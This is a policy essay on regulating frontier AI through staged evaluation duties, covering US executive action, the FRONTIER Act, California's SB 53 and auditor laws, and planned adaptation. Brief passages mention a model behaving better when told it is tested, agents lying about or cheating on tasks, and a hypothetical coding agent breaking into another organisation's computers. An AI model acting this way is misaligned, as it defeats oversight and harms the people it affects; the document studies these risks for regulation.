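The US government has chosen a voluntary approach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

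The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing or approval, so it imposes none of the four duties on AI companies.

An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order would have allowed up to 90 days of access. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for that draft in May after objections from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the final version "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called its voluntary character a fiction. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary in form but notes how much official machinery it creates.

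Hacking was a sensible place to start, because tests of hacking ability are the most mature. The order's secrecy is harder to defend. The benchmark is classified, and the order sets no public criteria for how officials and developers choose the trusted partners who get early access to powerful models. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish such criteria and that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the benchmark. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers.

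### Licensing without a known standard

Dean Ball argues that the review was never really voluntary, calling the order a de facto licensing system in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which he wrote in June 2026. Ball contributed to the Trump administration's AI strategy while working at the White House, and he now works for OpenAI, according to a note in the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. He says the piece does not represent OpenAI's views.

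Ball cites what happened to two models that month. The administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard that reassured them.

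Ball also doubted that the government could write a good standard soon. By his account, senior officials dismissed a new head of the government's AI testing centre, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of his appointment. The remaining staff were reportedly under an order to stop work for much of this period. Ball thought even a standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September.

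Ball's employer made one of the two restricted models, so he had an interest in the outcome. His claim about the order is also too strong. The government withdrew Fable 5 under export-control powers that existed before the order, and Anthropic restored access about two weeks later. Officials were therefore willing to allow access, at least after negotiating.

Later events have given more support to his complaint about the missing standard. The administration has kept the rules of its August review private, so a company can now comply with every published American requirement and still not know whether the government will let it keep selling a model.

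Ball also argues that companies need experience with real users to learn which safeguards work. Anthropic released Fable 5 with very strict safeguards, and he thinks the company could have learned from ordinary use how to make them less intrusive without reducing safety. This is a good argument against long approvals before release, and it supports monitoring after release, which would record what the company needs to learn.

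### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It divides developers into three tiers, and each tier has its own duties plus all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
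|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for an annual outside audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
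| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed independent verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The auditor checks each year whether the company follows its own safety plan, while the verifier judges whether the plan and the company's broader conduct are good enough. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass the audit and still get a critical report from its verifier.

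To judge what is good enough, the verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No existing test can measure the probability of such an incident with any precision. The standard could also permit large risks. If a verifier expected a model to bring $100 billion in benefits, a 5% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be acceptable, because the expected loss is only $50 billion.

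The bill is stronger on what happens after an assessment. The verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't hide an unfavorable one. The company then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven more days to judge that plan. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

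The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. This is a duty to act on evidence of danger rather than a condition for releasing a model.

The bill's reporting rules are also broader than California's. A company would have to report any loss of control of a model, even if no one was hurt, so the rules might have covered the Medicare breach.

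### A duty that waits for a verifier

Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government licenses the first one with room for clients. Suppose Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027 and officials issued that licence a year later. Developers would have until 1 March 2029 to hire a verifier, and its first report might not arrive until September 2029.

The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so the verification duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. The Hassabis proposal has a similar open-ended wait, but under the bill companies would still have to publish their plans, pay for annual audits and report incidents in the meantime. Congress's auditors would also report each year on how many verifiers existed and whether they could meet demand.

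King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Verifiers could change their tests without an act of Congress, and the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. The government could also revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

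Fear of losing its licence would be a verifier's main incentive to be careful. The company would choose its own verifier, so it could look for a lenient one. A licensed verifier would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that immunity, few firms might take the work, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them.

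Officials could raise the thresholds for the tiers but not lower them. If training becomes cheaper, a small company could build a dangerous model without reaching the spending threshold for audits. Newsom made a similar objection to SB 1047 in 2024.

### A bill under revision

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a possible December floor vote on a combined AI package, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January.

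*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would require more incident reporting, along with disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

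The largest change concerns state laws. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said this provision was aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The text could have left a long period in which neither level of government required verification, because the federal verification duty would start years later, if ever.

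The 19 November revision would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that ten days later Trahan had released only a summary. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wants one national standard and estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's assumptions.

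### California licenses auditors before requiring audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. They must also publish their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test, so legislators could pass it without waiting for mature tools. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They also think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

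In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors. One of them, AB 1405, will bar anyone from selling certain AI audits in California without registering with the state, starting in January 2029 (Mondaq, 2026). It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited work at the company within the past 12 months. They must describe the limits of each audit in their report and keep their records for at least ten years.

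SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, called an independent verification organisation, which must show the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria by May 2027, about a year ahead of the original timetable.

Neither law requires any company to have an audit. California is therefore building a supply of auditors before it requires companies to use them. This should reduce the risk of a rush to unqualified firms if audits become compulsory.

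SB 813 does give companies one incentive to buy an audit. If someone sues a company for harm that its AI model caused, having had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, though a court might count an audit in the company's favour. That could persuade careful companies to pay for audits. It also gives a lenient audit some legal value, so the state needs to enforce its independence rules from the start.

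On 18 November, a panel that Newsom had convened recommended much heavier duties for AI companies. Under the proposals in his announcement, carried by Random Lengths News, the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters.

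Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would also have required testing and a way to switch off dangerous models. The new proposals are stricter in several respects. Much had changed since the veto, including a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, but Newsom is also widely expected to run for president. He is leaving office, so others will have to turn the proposals into law. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He made no similar promise about compulsory testing in the statement CalMatters quotes.

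The panel recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to help fund a public computing service. This could make the shortage of assessors worse. Large companies would pay the surcharge if audits were compulsory, but while audits remain voluntary, it would discourage companies from buying them.

### Other American states, and Australia

New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. A New York bill would add rules for outside verification, under which verifiers would check whether a developer follows its own safety plan. Like the audits in the FRONTIER Act, these checks would not show whether the plan was any good.

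Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the original, but no court had ruled on it. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

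In Utah, even a bill without compulsory tests failed. The Republican proposal would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House told senators that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary. The bill's duties hardly depended on tests, so immature tests can't explain the White House's opposition.

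In November 2026, Australia's government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and compulsory independent evaluation. If the plans become law, Australia would go almost directly to the second duty, running tests and reporting the results. The leading frontier developers are all foreign, so Australia's main leverage would be access to its market. A company might decide that Australian sales don't justify a separate evaluation, so the regulator has good reason to accept sound evaluations that other governments have already seen.

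### Who waited, and what followed

The European Union waited for technical standards and national regulators before applying its high-risk rules, but it applied its frontier-model rules on time, without waiting for settled tests. The frontier duty refers to the state of the art, while the high-risk duty relied on official standards that nobody had finished. The number of companies and regulators involved probably also mattered, since the frontier rules affect a few large companies under a single regulator, and the high-risk rules affect far more companies under authorities in 27 countries.

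The US government decided against binding tests, but it still intervened when it became alarmed about a model. In June 2026, companies had less paperwork because there was no testing law, but Anthropic still had to switch off a product overnight.

California required disclosure early, through SB 53, but is waiting for qualified auditors before it requires audits. SB 53 did not capture the first hacks by AI agents, and less than a year after the law took effect, a state panel proposed broader and faster reporting. Supporters of early rules expect them to improve in roughly this way, but much of the new evidence came from victims and companies' voluntary statements rather than from SB 53.

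Nobody can yet tell which of these approaches makes AI safer. Developers sell largely the same models in Europe, California and Utah, and anyone can read a safety plan published for California. If a European rule led a company to fix a fault, Americans would benefit too, so comparing harm in the two places would not reveal the rule's effect. Better evidence would come from the problems found because of each requirement, such as faults that outside testers find after a company's own tests miss them. Governments can collect that evidence only if they require companies to record who found each fault and when.

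## How can a rule allow for a tool that is still improving?

A law can require more of companies as an AI test improves. While the test is weak, the law can require companies to run it and report the results, without blocking models that fail. If the test is shown to work, the law can require companies to act on bad results, and perhaps eventually to pass the test before releasing a model. For this to work, the law has to state in advance what evidence would justify stricter or looser requirements, and who judges that evidence.

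Officials can commit in advance to re-examine a rule, while somebody systematically gathers new facts for them to use. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) calls this planned adaptation. It found only five cases among 32 US initiatives that were supposed to revisit old rules. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects, while others learned but changed nothing. The road safety agency NHTSA, for example, published a series of reports on how its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the reports to adjust a rule.

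The most developed of the five programmes covers air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. Congress also funded ten years of research on one of them, airborne particles, to inform the coming reviews. The EPA at first measured all suspended particles. When studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. It could therefore replace a poor measure without a new law from Congress.

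AI tests will need the same kind of replacement, but much faster. The EPA often missed its five-year deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. Even so, a 2016 conference described in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) applied the idea to self-driving cars and synthetic biology, and *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive rules as the default for emerging technologies.

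### Evidence for a heavier duty

The easiest check is whether independent evaluators agree. A regulator can have two teams test the same model separately, then compare their results. Caban considers a benchmark result incomplete without a measure of agreement. Governments have begun to work together on such tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that South Korea and Singapore recently completed joint tests of whether AI agents leak data. But two teams can miss the same problem, so agreement alone should not justify a burdensome requirement.

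Planting faults in models is a better way to check what a test misses, and a rule can require more planted faults as the duty becomes stricter. A test that finds all of five planted faults catches at least 55% of similar faults, with 95% confidence. Finding all of 29 raises that minimum to 90%, and finding all of 299 raises it to 99%. The regulator also has to include models without planted faults to count false alarms.

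A test should also predict later incidents. Suppose a regulator tests 20 models before release, and three of them go on to cause serious incidents. If the scores were meaningless, the chance that all three would come from the five worst-scoring models would be under 1% (10 in 1,140). So a regulator can learn something from very few incidents, if it accounts for some models having far more users than others. This becomes harder once companies must act on bad scores, because if their precautions work, the worst-scoring models will cause few incidents and the test will look useless. So the regulator should also count near misses, such as attempted break-ins that a safeguard stopped.

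The regulator can check for gaming in two ways. If the model does much better on questions the company has seen than on new ones of equal difficulty, the company has probably tuned it to the test. If the model behaves better when told it is in a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment, a good score may not reflect its behaviour in ordinary use. Evaluators can also bias a result by choosing the pass mark after seeing the scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks them to register their methods, thresholds and decision rules publicly before they run the test.

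A regulator shouldn't average these results into one score. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns that strong evidence on one point can hide a serious weakness on another. For example, a deception test could get a respectable average because every evaluator agrees on its results, yet be unfit for use as a gate because models can easily tell they are being tested.

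| Duty | Evidence needed first | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Run and report | Instructions clear enough that two companies would run the same test, and a safe way to run it | The test no longer distinguishes between models |
| Act on a bad result | Independent teams agree, the test finds most planted faults, and false alarms are few enough for the precautions to be worth their cost | False alarms cost more than the precautions save |
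| Pass before release | All of the above with a much higher detection rate, plus scores that predict incidents and resist gaming | The detection rate falls, or a model that passed causes the kind of harm the test was meant to catch |

The middle duty needs less evidence than a gate because its errors do less harm. If the tool misses a problem with a model, the middle duty leaves that model no less regulated than before, whereas a gate would officially approve it. A gate also needs a pass mark, so officials must first decide how much risk is acceptable, as Levy and Perl propose.

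### Stepping back when a test stops working

Tests go out of date quickly, so the law also needs a way to reduce a duty, but cancelling it entirely would be dangerous. If a hacking test became useless because every new model solved it, cancelling the precautions tied to it would remove safeguards from the most capable models.

The law can treat good and bad results differently once a test fails its checks. A pass should lose its official effect immediately, but precautions that companies took because of earlier bad results should stay until a replacement test justifies lifting them. For example, AISI's Zero Energy test can no longer rank the two OpenAI models that always beat it, but under this rule OpenAI would still have to keep the precautions that those results justified.

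Someone other than the regulator should judge whether a test still works. In all five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who changed the rule, as the NTSB is from the FAA. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June discussion draft by the two sponsors of the later FRONTIER Act, would have given part of this job to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have catalogued AI evaluation methods and tested whether they work.

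### Legal devices

The statute should set the duty and leave the method to a regulator. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, illustrate why with California's vetoed SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and failed runs, but the threshold would still have needed changing, which would have required a new bill. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that voters have less control over an agency than over a legislature.

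A regulator can replace a method but can't fix a law built on the wrong idea. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems by their purpose. ChatGPT, released the next year, didn't fit that scheme because the same model could write poems, software or medical advice. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, which was fairly easy only because the Act had not yet passed.

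The law should schedule reviews to match how fast the technology changes. The AI Act requires a review of its lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and of broader matters such as enforcement every four years. Even a year is too long to wait between reviews of a hacking test, so the law should also require an immediate review when a test misses planted faults or a model that passed causes serious harm. Reviewers also need data on how the rules are working. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* finds that about 75% of the EU's recent digital laws require some collection of data about their effects, but only one requires real-time monitoring, and it covers only very large platforms.

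Expiry clauses are useful if they apply to the right part of a rule. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers of the largest models take part in government testing or pay at least $1 million a day. It sets no pass mark, so it is close to a duty to run tests and report the results. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system based on the results, and update the recommendation every year. The whole programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

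That plan would gather evidence before setting stricter rules, but only Congress could act on the recommendations. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed 27 bills into law in 2023, and that people have treated this bill as a political message with no serious chance of passing. An expiry date on the whole programme also favours anyone who wants it to end, since they only have to block a renewal. It would be better to keep the duty to test in place and let each test method expire after, say, a year unless the regulator finds that it still works.

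Companies also need a reason to report bad results. The law could waive the fine for a fault that a company reports promptly, but still require the company to fix the fault and compensate anyone harmed. A company that hid or altered evidence would lose this protection. Employees need protection too. California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Winter and Bullock support a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect AI workers who report substantial dangers even when nobody has broken a law.

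### If the evidence never arrives

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose laws that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example, which uses illustrative numbers, is a ban on exporting models that would greatly help an untrained person make a pathogen. The ban would begin after the commerce secretary found that an automated tool could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives.

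Such a trigger would limit costs for small companies, but it might never be met. To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, someone would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without any misses. Building or collecting those models would itself be a serious hazard. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that the danger may arrive before the tool is available, and that a malicious developer could use the tool to train a more dangerous model.

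California's 1960 law on car pollution had a similar trigger, which gave carmakers little reason to develop pollution controls. O'Keefe and Frazier expect their trigger to encourage tool developers, who could count on a market. It may, but independent developers of AI tests need access to the models, and the AI companies control that access.

A law should therefore set a deadline for the evidence. If the deadline passes without it, companies could keep running the test and reporting the results, but also take precautions that don't depend on the test. For example, if no deception test had met the criteria by January 2029, a developer might have to get a person's approval before its agents changed important live systems. Companies that disliked this rule would have a reason to help produce a better test.

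### One coding agent under three duties

Suppose a company wants to release a new coding agent in January 2027, and a law sets separate duties for incident reporting, hacking tests and deception tests.

**Incident reporting** can already support a duty to act. If the agent breaks into another organisation's computers while the company is testing it, the company should have to tell the regulator within days, warn the victim and restrict the agent until it has fixed the cause. The rule must define an incident carefully, because a broad definition could bury the regulator in trivial reports. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, for example, counts any system that behaves "contrary to its instruction" as a loss-of-control scenario. Read literally, this would include a coding agent that ignored a request to use shorter variable names, and a regulator that required reports of such events would struggle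 to find the serious ones.

Before relying more heavily on these reports, the regulator would need to know how many incidents the company misses. Suppose the company finds 20, outside researchers find 10, and five are on both lists. The company has found half of the outsiders' cases, so it has probably found about half of all cases, which suggests a total of about 40. If both groups mostly notice the obvious incidents, the true total is higher. The regulator could put more trust in reports from a company that found nearly everything outsiders found. A new model has no incident reports to judge it by before release, but a regulator could delay a company's next release until the company had fixed the causes of earlier incidents.

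**The hacking test** can also justify requiring a company to act on a high score. If the agent takes over a well-defended test network, the company should have to limit who can use the agent's full hacking ability and watch for misuse. A low score should not exempt the company from any requirement. Before a low score could count in the company's favor, well-funded independent teams would have to try and fail to draw more hacking ability from the model, and low-scoring models would have to be absent from later attacks. Even then, testers might have overlooked a route to harm.

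A gate based on safeguards is more realistic. Testers would try to get forbidden hacking help from the finished product, and the company could not release it until their success rate fell below a stated limit. The regulator would first need evidence that the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers. It would also need someone else to check its work, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes for the US government's classified hacking benchmark.

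The deception test can justify only a requirement that companies run it and report the results. If it catches the agent lying about its work, the company should have to investigate and respond, because the deception is real. But no score should trigger or remove a fixed set of precautions. The tools also have large gaps. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none covering abilities central to a loss of control, such as evading human oversight or self-replicating.

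The deception test could support a heavier duty if the agent behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, and if the test caught habits that had arisen by accident as well as planted ones. The regulator could also compare test results with real use. If the agent cheated on 4% of test tasks, and careful reviewers found a similar rate in the company's own use of it, that would be some evidence that the test predicts real behaviour. If the reviewers found a rate of 30%, the regulator should use the test only to find examples of bad behaviour.

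### Where staged duties can fail

Interim rules often become permanent. The initiatives that McCray and colleagues examined included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them. They suggest that agencies may fear looking weak if they change their minds, and that companies may prefer a stable bad rule to a changing one. Some agency officials told them that budgets were too stretched to re-examine old rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early choices about SB 53 to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. This is a strong objection, and review dates only partly answer it. Legislators should therefore start with a duty worth keeping even if nobody ever revises it. A duty to report incidents meets that standard, but a requirement to pass today's deception tests doesn't.

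A permanent rule also reduces the demand for evidence. McCray and colleagues argue that researchers and funders have little reason to study a question that officials regard as settled. A scheduled review gives them a reason, so it is useful even when it runs late.

Regulators may not have enough staff to carry out the reviews. Winter and Bullock report that the American and European governments are struggling to hire AI experts, because companies can pay many times more. Britain's AISI gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little. The opening stage needs fewer people. By their account, the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Later stages need money set aside in advance. Reviews of American nutrition standards used to happen about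 every five years, but became irregular after steady funding ended.

Companies could also slow the collection of evidence that would lead to stricter duties, by delaying access, disputing results or funding only favourable research. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* advises regulators to plan for such reactions. Outside evaluators therefore need a legal right of access, and companies should have to keep records in a standard form. Delay would also be less attractive to companies if they have to take precautions when no evidence arrives. None of this would stop a company from quietly assigning its best staff to other work, so the regulator also needs money for its own research.

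The public may also mistake a reported result for approval. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that advocates of AI evaluation want it to build trust that the models are safe. Companies will be tempted to advertise that a model has been through government-required testing, even if it did badly. The law could ban that claim and require each published result to begin with a statement of what the test could not have detected. It should also not give legal value to a passing result too soon. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that using an approved compliance tool might protect a company from negligence claims. That would be reasonable if the tool had met the standard for a gate, but with a weaker tool, a reported result would in effect count as approval.
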